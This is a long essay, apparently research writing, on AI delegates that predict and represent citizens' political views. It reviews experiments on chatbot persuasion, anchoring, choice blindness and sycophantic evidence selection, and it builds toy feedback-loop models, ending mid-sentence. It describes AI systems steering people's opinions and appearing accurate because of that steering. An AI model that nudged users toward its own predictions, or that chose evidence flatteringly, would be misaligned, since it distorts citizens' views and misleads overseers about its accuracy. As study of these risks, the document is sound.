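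The methods that changed people's attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy strategy was among the best at increasing support for the petition, but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. The models mostly changed the attitudes of people who hadn't supported the cause, and mostly got signatures from people who already supported it.

Tapping "agree" takes less effort than signing a petition. A delegate could probably get more of its citizens to tap by changing the wording or timing of its request. It would then store the taps as evidence of their views, even though those views had hardly changed. A briefing could also change Marta's mind without getting her to respond, and the delegate would miss the change.

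### Voting advice

In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots as voting advisers before a general election. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. Its press release, *AP warns* (2025), reported that either Geert Wilders's right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% with one chatbot. Several smaller parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

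The chatbots already had the voters' views but matched them to the wrong parties. A delegate could therefore have an accurate record of its citizen's views and still give her bad advice because its information about the choices is poor.

The authority repeated the exercise with five chatbots before the municipal elections in March 2026. Local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections but made up only 1% of the chatbots' first choices, according to *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*, a report by the Dutch news agency ANP. The authority says this is because the models' training data contained relatively little about local parties. The chatbots declined to give advice in only 7% of requests, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*.

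Neither test measured whether voters follow the advice, but some do ask for it. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* that before the UK's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use one for the 2025 election. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because older online voting tools mainly attract educated people interested in politics, while a chatbot can start from whatever a person knows and cares about.

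A field experiment with American state legislators suggests that advice can change people's views with almost no argument behind it. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017), legislators sent their constituents official letters with randomly varied content. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue and argued for it at length, while others gave the position with very little justification. In a telephone survey that appeared unrelated to the letters, constituents often adopted their legislator's position, even when the letter had offered little justification. Voters who had disagreed with the position did not think worse of the legislator for taking it.

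The legislators' letters changed people's views mainly because of who had sent them, whereas the number of claims seemed to matter most in the chatbot experiments. A delegate could influence people in both ways. If Marta comes to regard hers as a competent representative, the note at the bottom of the briefing about how it will vote may influence her even if she skips the rest. Broockman and Butler's results can't show whether people would defer to software in the same way, since an elected legislator has a public record and can lose office.

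### From a paid experiment to a delegate in daily use

The most serious reason to doubt the chatbot experiments is that the researchers paid people to take part. In the contest with debaters, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to discuss pension rules with a chatbot for that long, and Hackenburg and colleagues treat attention as a major limit on AI persuasion outside surveys. People with firm loyalties may avoid such conversations altogether, as *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) notes about its chatbot, which was designed to challenge what partisans expected of their opponents. Competing messages from parties, friends and the news would probably weaken the effect further.

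Another objection, that participants might just give the answer they think the researchers want, is less convincing because some of the effect lasted long after the experiment. About a third of the American shift in Lin and colleagues' study remained after a month, as did 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 *Science* study. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the contest with debaters again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is small but still distinguishable from zero, while the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

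A delegate partly avoids the attention problem, since its citizen has signed up for its messages and expects them. A briefing can also affect a vote held two days later, even if most of the shift in the citizen's views would fade by the following spring. The delegate's record of the citizen's answers doesn't fade in the same way. Marta might return to her old doubts about road charges within a few months, while the "agree" she tapped in the week of the vote continues to shape predictions about parking fees. The record could therefore become less accurate over time even if each briefing affects her only temporarily.

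Researchers know least about the effect of a delegate's repeated contact with citizens. The main experiments measured the effect of a single conversation about an issue, not of years of messages from the same source. Hackenburg and colleagues say the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. The effects of several briefings with the same slant could add up, with each briefing arriving before the effect of the last has worn off. But citizens could also learn to recognise the slant and discount it, or stop reading the briefings.

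In experiments, using personal data to persuade people had a smaller effect than many feared. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and trained others on people's demographic and political details as well. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one. In Lin and colleagues' Polish study, personalisation made supporters of the liberal candidate Rafał Trzaskowski say they were more likely to vote, but it had no clear effect on which candidate participants chose. A delegate would know much more about its citizen than these models did, including which of its past briefings had persuaded her. None of these experiments tested that kind of knowledge, so the small effects are only moderately reassuring.

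The effect of trust is harder to judge. The persuaders and their audiences in these experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. The evidence from the legislators' letters is consistent with this. On the other hand, people can resist when they know that somebody is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before the conversation, that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and reproduced its instructions word for word. The card made the chatbot less persuasive on issues that the researchers had picked because AI was good at changing minds about them. But knowing about the intent doesn't always prevent persuasion. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments changed their views even though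 they knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

A delegate would have no such intent to disclose, at least officially. Marta would have less reason to be wary of it than of a campaign's chatbot, because it presents its recommendation as what she would want.

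## What happens when people are told what they would prefer

A campaign's chatbot can give Marta arguments for road charges, but a delegate can also tell her "you would vote yes". That message is a claim about Marta rather than an argument for the bill, and she has some reason to believe it because the delegate based it on her own answers. Hidalgo's digital twin and the proxy that Schneier and Sanders describe in AI Frontiers both need messages like this, since users correct these systems by checking their guesses.

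The message could make itself true in at least three ways. Marta may start from the predicted vote when she works out her own view and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. She may treat the prediction as evidence about what kind of person she is, and infer her view from that. Or she may let it stand because objecting takes effort, which changes the delegate's record of her but not her opinion. If she infers her view from the prediction, her opinion itself changes, and she would probably vote the same way without a delegate.

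### Anchoring on a predicted rating

The clearest evidence on anchoring comes from an experiment in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and Curley, 2011), in which 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Some read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 4.5, and others read that it had predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 among people who saw the high prediction, 2.78 among those who saw the low one, and 3.22 among those who saw none. It made no difference whether people saw the prediction before or after the episode, so the prediction probably affected how they chose a rating rather than how much they enjoyed the show.

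The effect nearly vanished when the researchers described the system as an early test version making a tentative guess. The average ratings were then 3.08 and 2.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a later experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions from a real recommendation algorithm. The researchers had raised or lowered many of the predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 points. For every point they added or subtracted, people's ratings moved about 0.35 points in the same direction. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the work, describes the effect as linear, so larger errors shift people's ratings more.

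These ratings would normally go back into the system as training data. If a prediction is one point too high, the viewer's rating rises by about a third of a point, and the system records an error of 0.65 instead of 1. The system seems more accurate than it is, and it then learns from a rating it helped to produce. A delegate that asks Marta to confirm a predicted vote has the same problem.

Unaltered predictions had no effect on the average rating in the second television experiment. They may still have influenced individual ratings, because a real algorithm's guesses are too high for some people and too low for others, and the effects could cancel out in the average. If people were moving towards the predictions from both sides, the gaps between predicted and actual ratings should have varied less than without predictions. They did vary slightly less with the jokes (a standard deviation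 of 0.97 points, against 1.07) but not with the television shows (0.96 against 0.94). It's therefore unclear how strongly an algorithm's ordinary errors influence people's ratings.

The effect is hard to remove afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting the ratings by algorithm worked poorly, most likely because the effect varies a lot between people and between items. It recommends avoiding the bias when collecting the ratings. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing predictions as graphics rather than numbers reduced the effect, but no design removed it completely. They traced part of the effect to the prediction and the rating using the same scale, so some of the shift may be in how people use the scale rather than in what they like. But a delegate that predicts "yes" and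 then asks for a yes or no also uses the same scale for both.

### Inferring a view from a label

People also learn about themselves from what others seem to think of them. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) found in *An Audience of One* that an advertisement targeted at someone because of their online behavior can act as a label, even if its content doesn't describe that person.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment in which 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "sophisticated" American classics. Everyone saw the same advertisement, but the researchers told some students that it was based on their browsing. Those students were more likely than the others to say it implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would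 buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students who believed the advertiser had picked them for their age and gender showed no such increase in interest in the coupon. In another experiment, people who received a targeted advertisement for an environmentally friendly product later donated more readily to an environmental cause, because they now saw themselves as greener.

The label affected people only if it was plausible. Targeted advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. A delegate's labels would probably be plausible, because it bases them on what the person has said.

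If delegates work the same way, a prediction based on Marta's own answers should influence her more than one based on her age and education. A prediction should also influence her more if it comes with an explanation, such as "you have often put clean air ahead of convenience". The explanation makes the prediction easier for her to check, but it also tells her more about who she supposedly is. A general label could also affect more of her decisions than a predicted vote. If Marta accepts that she puts clean air first, she has a reason to support road charges, higher parking fees and a ban on wood stoves. The Stanford student accepted a label of this kind when his agent told him he didn't want to restrict companies.

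*Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, an article in The Conversation by the same researchers, cites a classic study in which people who had just given money were more likely to give again if someone called them "charitable". Even an accurate label, then, can change what people do next.

### Letting the prediction stand

Marta's delegate votes yes unless she objects, which makes the prediction a default. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) gives some idea of how often she would change it. It asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on political propositions and had an AI model write a paragraph stating each opinion, based on a rating, some bullet points or a paragraph from the participant. Participants then had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their view. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of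 the edits were small.

Many of the other paragraphs may have been accurate, since the model had the participant's own view to work from. A low editing rate therefore doesn't prove that people accept mistakes. It does show that a delegate is likely to get few corrections, even from people whom researchers have recruited and asked to make them, and Marta has less reason to make them than those participants did.

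Accepting a default needn't change a person's opinion, at least at first. But people partly work out what they think by looking at what they have done. Suppose Marta ignores a message from her delegate, and it votes for road charges by default. If the delegate later reminds her that she voted for the charges, she may conclude that she supports them.

### Answers that people never gave

Researchers at Lund University have tested a more extreme case, in which people see a false record of their own views. Their experiments rely on choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when someone swaps what they chose for something else. In the group's first demonstration, participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, received the other one, and often explained why they had chosen it.

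Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral questions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a paper survey. A weakly glued slip then came off the first page, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should. Participants read aloud and discussed three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. They missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. Even when they had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

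During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked voters which of the two main coalitions they supported and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the coalitions. While a voter filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a second form with enough answers changed to favour the other side, and stuck it over the original. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the scores, and 92% of voters accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp.

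Participants' voting intentions moved 15.9 points on a 100-point scale towards the false result, compared with 1.7 points in a control group. About 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting one to being undecided. The often-quoted figure that 48% of voters were open to switching also includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. The researchers revealed the trick straight away, so the experiment can't show whether any of the change would have lasted.

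*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which 372 people, mostly students, marked their agreement with 12 policies on a tablet. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale, which the researchers didn't reveal until a week later. Half of the participants only read out and confirmed the displayed answers, while the others also explained their reasons. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers, then rated the same policies again a few minutes later and a week later.

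After a week, people's views on the altered answers they had accepted were still about 10 points closer to the false position if they had only confirmed those answers, and about 20 points closer if they had explained them. Between 41% and 47% of these views were still on the other side of the midpoint from where they started. Without tampering, 12–17% of views crossed the midpoint.

The figures of 10 and 20 points overstate the average effect of a false record because they leave out the people who noticed. People were also less sure of the answers they went on to accept, so accepted and corrected answers were not randomly divided. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem, and shows that the false record moved views by about 12 points after a few minutes and by 5 to 7 points after a week. That is still a large effect for a display that people saw once and that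 contained no argument.

Asking people for reasons made the change larger. This is a problem for delegates, because asking citizens why they hold a view is one of the best ways to learn about them. If the delegate wrongly believes that Marta supports road charges and asks her why, she may come up with reasons and persuade herself. Correcting the delegate may not fully protect her. In the second experiment, people who talked for longer before correcting a false answer moved further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that they had begun to argue for the false position before realising it was wrong.

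### Bills on which people have no settled view

Political scientists have long doubted that people have an opinion on every policy. In the 1960s Philip Converse found that many Americans gave different answers to the same policy question from one interview to the next, with no clear trend. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random, and he called such answers non-attitudes. John Zaller later argued that people hold a mixture of considerations for and against a policy, and answer from whichever ones come to mind when someone asks. When George Bishop and other survey researchers asked about laws that don't exist, a sizeable minority of people gave an opinion.

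On Zaller's account, telling Marta "you would vote yes" could affect her answer by bringing the reasons for a yes to mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports something similar among people writing with AI. The AI's suggestions anchored their thinking to particular ways of seeing an issue and affected which ideas felt natural to follow up, but the study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment on disputed health topics, found that AI summaries above search results acted as a persuasive cue, especially for people who knew less about the topic or trusted AI more.

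The Swedish experiments don't fit Converse's account very well. When the software left an answer alone, participants gave almost the same answer a week later, so they did have stable views. But they could still lose track of those views when shown a false record of their answers. Strandberg and colleagues found no sign that politically involved people were better at noticing the false answers. How sure a person was of the particular answer mattered more. In the second experiment, average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the answers participants corrected and 58 for the ones they accepted.

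Marta would presumably have had very little confidence in any answer about road charges. She has no earlier view to compare the first prediction with, so she has no basis for rejecting it, and it may create her view. Suppose her neighbour has never thought about road charges either, but he reads a different newspaper, and his delegate predicts no where hers predicted yes. If both accept their delegate's prediction, two people who had no opinion now disagree, and both delegates have recorded a correct prediction.

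### From false records to honest predictions

The Swedish participants believed they were looking at their own answers, while an honest delegate would tell Marta that its answer was a guess. Strandberg and colleagues think the lasting change depends on people acquiring a false belief about what they used to think, which a clearly labelled prediction doesn't give them.

An Argentine version of the Swedish experiment came closer to testing a prediction. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. They ran it shortly before the second round of the 2015 presidential election. In the online version, people did not notice 55% of the altered answers. The website then told them that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they did not intend to vote for. Only 5% of them changed their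 voting intention, against 3.9% of a control group whose answers the researchers had not altered, and that difference could be due to chance. In a smaller face-to-face version with 56 people, nobody changed their vote. Some said they felt too strongly about the other party, and others said the questions had not captured what they really believed.

This is the best evidence that people will reject a wrong prediction about themselves, even from an impressive-sounding system. But it concerned a choice between two famous candidates in a bitterly divided country. In Sweden, too, about half of the voters who resisted the false total gave their ideology or past votes as the reason. Marta has nothing like that to rely on when judging a technical bill on road charges. The Argentine results seem useful for predicting how she would react if a delegate told her she was in the wrong party, but of little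 use for most of what it would actually tell her.

Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in answers that had been altered than in the ones they had really given, even when they didn't ask to change the altered answers. So a delegate might catch some of its mistakes by asking a citizen how sure they are, as well as whether they agree.

Another precaution, suggested by the sitcom experiment, is to present every prediction as tentative, but this may not work for long. A delegate as accurate as the best model in the Brazilian experiment would be wrong about one time in four, but right often enough for Marta to start trusting it, however tentatively its predictions were worded. As her trust grew, its mistakes would probably influence her more.

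Some delegates could also produce a false record by accident. A Habermolt user who comes across an opinion her agent wrote weeks earlier may not remember whether she said it herself. A delegate that stores its guesses alongside its citizen's own statements, without marking them as guesses, would put the citizen in much the same position as the Swedish participants.

Recent studies have started to show people their own AI twins, but most don't measure whether the twins influence people's opinions. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) built twins to answer surveys for 88 online workers. Each worker saw the twin's prediction only after giving an answer, so the prediction couldn't affect it. But a delegate that saves its citizen time can't always wait for her to answer first. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) had agents argue for people in a policy discussion,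 then asked those people whether their agent had represented their opinions accurately and whether it had said things they wouldn't say. People would also call the agent accurate if it had persuaded them, so their answers can't rule out influence.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that people are open to advice from a version of themselves. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested mental health chatbots that imitated their users. Many participants felt that the chatbot's recommendations closely matched their own behaviour, and this made them more receptive to its advice. One described it as the extra push needed to make decisions. These are the participants' own impressions, and the study doesn't show that they would have decided differently without the chatbot.

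*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) comes closer to showing that a twin can change a decision. People aged 18 to 28 described a choice they faced, such as whether to go to graduate school or start work, and some of them then talked to an avatar of themselves 30 years older. When the system added a third option of its own, more people chose a new alternative than in a control group that only imagined the future. The researchers present this as expanding people's choices, and it may well have done so. But the plan these people adopted came from the system, and they heard about it from an avatar that looked and spoke like them.

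None of these studies appears to have checked whether a twin's predictions had a lasting effect on anyone's political views. The longest follow-up so far on a political message of this kind was one week, in the Swedish experiments, where participants saw the false answers only once. A delegate could repeat its prediction every time a related bill came up. In 2011, Adomavicius and colleagues asked how far a system could pull people if it kept giving them biased predictions, and nobody seems to have answered that question for political views.

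## A worked model of one citizen and one delegate

Simple arithmetic can show what the pull of repeated predictions depends on. The model below is an illustration with made-up numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real citizens and delegates.

Let x be Marta's support for road charges on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 means she would vote yes. Let m be her delegate's estimate of x. In each round the delegate tells her its estimate, and she moves a share a of the way towards it. She also tells the delegate what she thinks, and it moves its estimate a share b of the way towards her view:

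new x = x + a(m − x)

new m = m + b(x − m)

The parameter a measures how strongly the delegate persuades the citizen, and b measures how fast the delegate learns from her. Both are positive, and in the examples they add up to less than 1.

### An error that becomes the citizen's own view

If we multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them, Marta's move contributes ab(m − x) and the delegate's contributes ab(x − m). These cancel, so bx + am is the same after every round. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the gap between m and x shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b each round, so Marta and her delegate end up at the same number. Since bx + am doesn't change, that number must be (bx₀ + am₀)/(a + b), where x₀ and m₀ are the starting values.

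Marta's own view ends up shifting toward the delegate's by a share a/(a + b) of the delegate's first error. Suppose she starts at 40, the delegate wrongly puts her at 60, and a = 0.1. The table compares a delegate that learns fairly fast (b = 0.3) with one that learns slowly (b = 0.05).

| Round | Marta, b = 0.3 | Delegate, b = 0.3 | Marta, b = 0.05 | Delegate, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
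| 1 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 |
| 2 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 43.7 | 58.2 |
| 3 | 43.9 | 48.2 | 45.1 | 57.4 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 50.7 | 54.6 |
| 20 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

If the delegate learns fast, its estimate and Marta's opinion both end at 45. Her opinion has moved 5 points toward the delegate's original estimate, a quarter of the initial 20-point error, but she still opposes the charges, and the delegate correctly predicts a no from the third round on. If the delegate learns slowly, both end near 53. It predicts yes in every round, which becomes correct in the ninth, when Marta's opinion passes 50.

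Somebody who checked the two delegates' accuracy after 20 rounds would find errors of 0.0 and 0.8 points, and would probably approve both. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They give conditions under which a system that retrains on data containing its own predictions sees its measured errors shrink to zero. In the two-equation model, any pair of values with m = x is a resting point, including 45 and 53, so low error can't show which one Marta would have reached without the delegate. (In the theory of performative prediction, each of these resting points is performatively stable.)

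Because 40 and 60 are equally far from 50, Marta changes sides only if a is larger than b, that is, if the delegate persuades her faster than it learns from her. A value of 0.1 for a is not implausibly high, since people's joke ratings moved about 0.35 points for each point that Adomavicius and colleagues added to a prediction. No comparable measurement of b exists for a political delegate, and b would fall if citizens answered less often.

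### A citizen who keeps a baseline view

The first version of the model assumes that Marta's old opinion has no further hold on her once she has moved. Suppose instead that she keeps a baseline view, s, which pulls her back. The delegate now learns her current view immediately but always reads it c points too high, perhaps because the underlying language model has a political lean:

x = (1 − a)s + am

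m = x + c

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 − a)s + ax + ac. Solving for x shows that Marta settles at s + ac/(1 − a). The delegate settles c points above her, at s + c/(1 − a).

If the delegate has no bias, c is zero and she returns to s. With a baseline of 40, a first estimate of 60 and a = 0.3, her view goes to 46, then 41.8, then 40.5. The error is soon gone, but it could still matter if the vote took place in the first round.

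With a constant bias of 10 points and a = 0.3, Marta settles 4.3 points above her baseline and the delegate settles 14.3 points above it. The first message alone would move her 3 points, so the loop adds another 1.3. If her baseline is 40, she ends at 44.3 and would still vote no, while the delegate ends at 54.3 and votes yes. A citizen with a baseline of 46 would end just above 50 and change sides. In both cases, comparing the delegate with the citizen's current answers would show a 10-point error but not the citizen's own shift.

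The worst combination is a constant bias and lasting influence. If Marta has no baseline to pull her back, a = 0.1, and the delegate always reads her c = 10 points too high, she moves up one point every round until she reaches the top of the scale. A delegate that learns faster makes her drift faster, because it keeps up with her and repeats its error from each new position. If it moves only a share b of the way to its biased reading each round, her drift settles at abc/(a + b), which is 0.75 points a round with b = 0.3 and 0.33 with b = 0.05.

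The harm depends first on whether the delegate's influence on Marta lasts. If it fades, the effect of a single mistake disappears and a constant bias does limited damage. If it lasts, Marta is protected from a bad first guess when the delegate learns her views faster than it persuades her, but she isn't protected from a recurring bias.

Most of the evidence on persuasion favours the version with a baseline, since the effect of a conversation with a chatbot fades over the following months. Models of this kind, in which people stay attached to their initial views, are called Friedkin–Johnsen models. Davidson and Ye (2025) note in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* that this kind of model has extensive empirical support. But someone who has never thought about road charges may have no baseline to return to, in which case the first version could be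 more accurate.

### The same loop in house prices

The best measurements of a loop like this come from the American property website Zillow, which publishes an automatic estimate of each home's value. Sellers and buyers see the estimates, and Zillow uses the resulting prices to update them. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used sudden changes in Zillow's algorithm to separate the effect of the estimates from other influences on prices. A 1% higher estimate before a home went on sale raised the asking price by 0.73%. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08%.

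They then simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised the estimates by 20% on average. Prices jumped, but returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Real data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic fitted this pattern, because prices that had been pushed unusually high or low in some areas converged again within a few months.

The simulated prices recover because each home has a fixed baseline price, which the estimates never change. Fu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to each effect in the loop being smaller than one, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the first version of Marta's model, a is only 0.1, and two-thirds of the slow delegate's error still becomes permanent. A fixed baseline is reasonable for houses, where buyers can compare a home with others and lose money if they overpay. Marta gets no such correction if she adopts a mistaken view of her own opinion.

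Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, reach a gloomier conclusion with a model in which people's reliance on the algorithm changes. As sale prices move towards the estimates, the algorithm appears more accurate and reports more confidence, so sellers rely on it more. If nothing interrupts this process, the model's estimates eventually match sale prices perfectly, but neither has any connection to what homes are worth. From Zillow data, they estimated an average reliance of 15%, far below complete reliance, meaning that a $10,000 higher estimate raised the expected sale price by $1,500.

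Still, the mechanism would be a serious problem in a delegate. In the baseline model, a 10-point bias moves Marta 4.3 points when a = 0.3, 10 points when a = 0.5 and 40 points when a = 0.8. If a record of correct predictions led her to trust the delegate more, the same bias could do more damage, even if the delegate's own influence had produced part of that record.

### Recommenders that push users towards an extreme

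In the first version of the model, Marta always ends up between her own starting view and the delegate's first estimate. In several published models of recommendation systems, people can move outside that range. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models one user and one news website. At each step the site shows an article that is either fully for or fully against some policy. The user's new opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, her current opinion and the article's position. The headline alone influences her, even if she doesn't click. She is more likely to click on articles she agrees with. Most of the time the site shows whichever side has had the better click rate, and occasionally it shows the other.

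A user who starts at 65 on Marta's scale clicks on a supportive article 65% of the time and on a critical one 35% of the time. In one case that Rossi and colleagues simulate, the site shows the side with the better record 95% of the time, and the initial opinion and the new article have equal weight. Under their formula, this user's long-run average is 80 if the site settles on supportive articles, 35 if it settles on critical ones, and 57.5 if it chooses articles at random. Chance differences in the early clicks can therefore determine whether a mild supporter becomes a strong supporter or an opponent. Showing more random articles reduces both the distortion and the number of clicks.

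The crucial difference is what each system sends. Marta's delegate tells her "you are at 60", so it has no effect once its estimate is correct. The website can only send articles from the two ends of the scale, so it would pull a moderate user towards one end even if its estimate of her view were exact. A real delegate could easily work more like the website. "You would vote yes" leaves out how moderate her view is, and a briefing written for someone who probably supports the bill may consist mostly of arguments for it. If so, the two-equation model understates how far Marta could move.

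An agreeable chatbot can have a similar effect on a user who reasons perfectly well. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who begins undecided between a true and a false claim. She repeatedly says which one she leans towards, and the chatbot often replies with the evidence that best supports it. She updates her belief by the rules of probability, without realising that the chatbot selects evidence to match her leaning. Some simulated users became almost certain of the truth and others almost certain of the falsehood, although the chatbot favoured neither claim. Limiting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty less common but didn't eliminate it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes the same problem as a system with two resting points, one of them delusional, between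 which a user's opinion can switch. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) derives conditions under which a user's interest becomes extreme.

Polls may not reveal such changes. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, apply the same opinion equation to a whole population of users. In one case they consider, the recommendations have the same spread as people's initial opinions, and those initial opinions have almost no lasting influence. Each person then ends up close to the recommendation they happened to receive, but the overall distribution of opinions does not change. Delegates could likewise move Marta to yes and her neighbour to no without changing the total vote.

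### Resistance, events and other people

In the two-equation model, Marta has no way to resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds users who can ignore recommendations, and whose opinions drift back towards their original position when they do. Users who keep clicking end up at a fixed mixture of their original opinion and the recommendation. Those who gradually stop clicking return to where they started, and those who cut back only when they notice they have moved too far can stay within a limit they choose. That last strategy depends on remembering one's original opinion, which many participants in the Swedish choice blindness experiments failed to do. Unlike a news site, a delegate may also go on voting from an old estimate while the citizen ignores it.

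People probably don't move a constant share of the way each round either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly saw whether an AI's answer was right and then reported how accurate they expected it to be. In 67% of cases, the reported belief didn't change. These beliefs were about an AI's accuracy rather than politics, but Marta might similarly ignore most messages and move a lot after a few. If this happened at random, her average final view would be the same as in the model, although any particular citizen could end up well above or below it. Doubling the first error in Marta's model also doubles her shift, but in practice the effects of errors may not be proportional to their size. In the simulations in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius,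 2024), large biases in users' ratings did disproportionately large harm to a recommender's later performance.

Suppose a new bus line opens and raises Marta's baseline from 40 to 60. If her delegate still puts her at 40 and a = 0.3, its message holds her at 54 in that round. A delegate can therefore slow a real change of mind, which is another reason to want it to learn fast. But people's answers also vary for no lasting reason, and a delegate with b close to 1 would mistake a careless tap for a real change of mind. The model represents the delegate's estimate as a single number, with no measure of its uncertainty.

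Marta also hears about road charges from friends and the news, which can affect her views. When Davidson and Ye simulated many users of a video platform, populations that started out neutral were more likely to become polarised, while those already polarised did not become more so.

Fast learning can also be harmful when one system learns from everybody. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who learn from one another and from an AI that trains on their beliefs. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting people's beliefs in its training reliably improves what they learn across different social networks, because the AI keeps feeding back opinions it has already influenced. The table measures how far one citizen moves from her own starting view, while Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far a whole population ends up from the best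 estimate its combined information would allow, so the two results are compatible. A company running millions of delegates on one shared model would have to worry about both effects.

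## Performative prediction applied to citizens' votes

Each model of Marta and her delegate so far has assumed a particular rule for how she responds. Performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change what they predict, needs much weaker assumptions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field with *Performative Prediction*. Its first example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper doesn't discuss AI delegates, but the theory also applies if we replace borrowers and their loans with citizens and their votes.

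In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed body of data, but in performative prediction the data depend on which model is deployed. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the pattern of citizens' descriptions and votes that would result from deploying that model. If one model's briefings and predictions lead more people to support road charges than another's, D(θ) differs between the two models. A developer doesn't know the map in advance and sees data only for the models it has deployed.

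The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over the data z in D(θ)

Here z is one citizen's description and vote, and the loss ℓ measures the model's error on it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. A deployed model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model can be stable without being optimal, or optimal without being stable.

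### A delegate that gains accuracy by steering

Suppose that 60% of citizens with Marta's description would support road charges if their delegates told them nothing. The delegates share one model, and each tells its citizen f, the probability that someone like her will vote yes. The forecast pulls support halfway towards itself, so the share who then vote yes is

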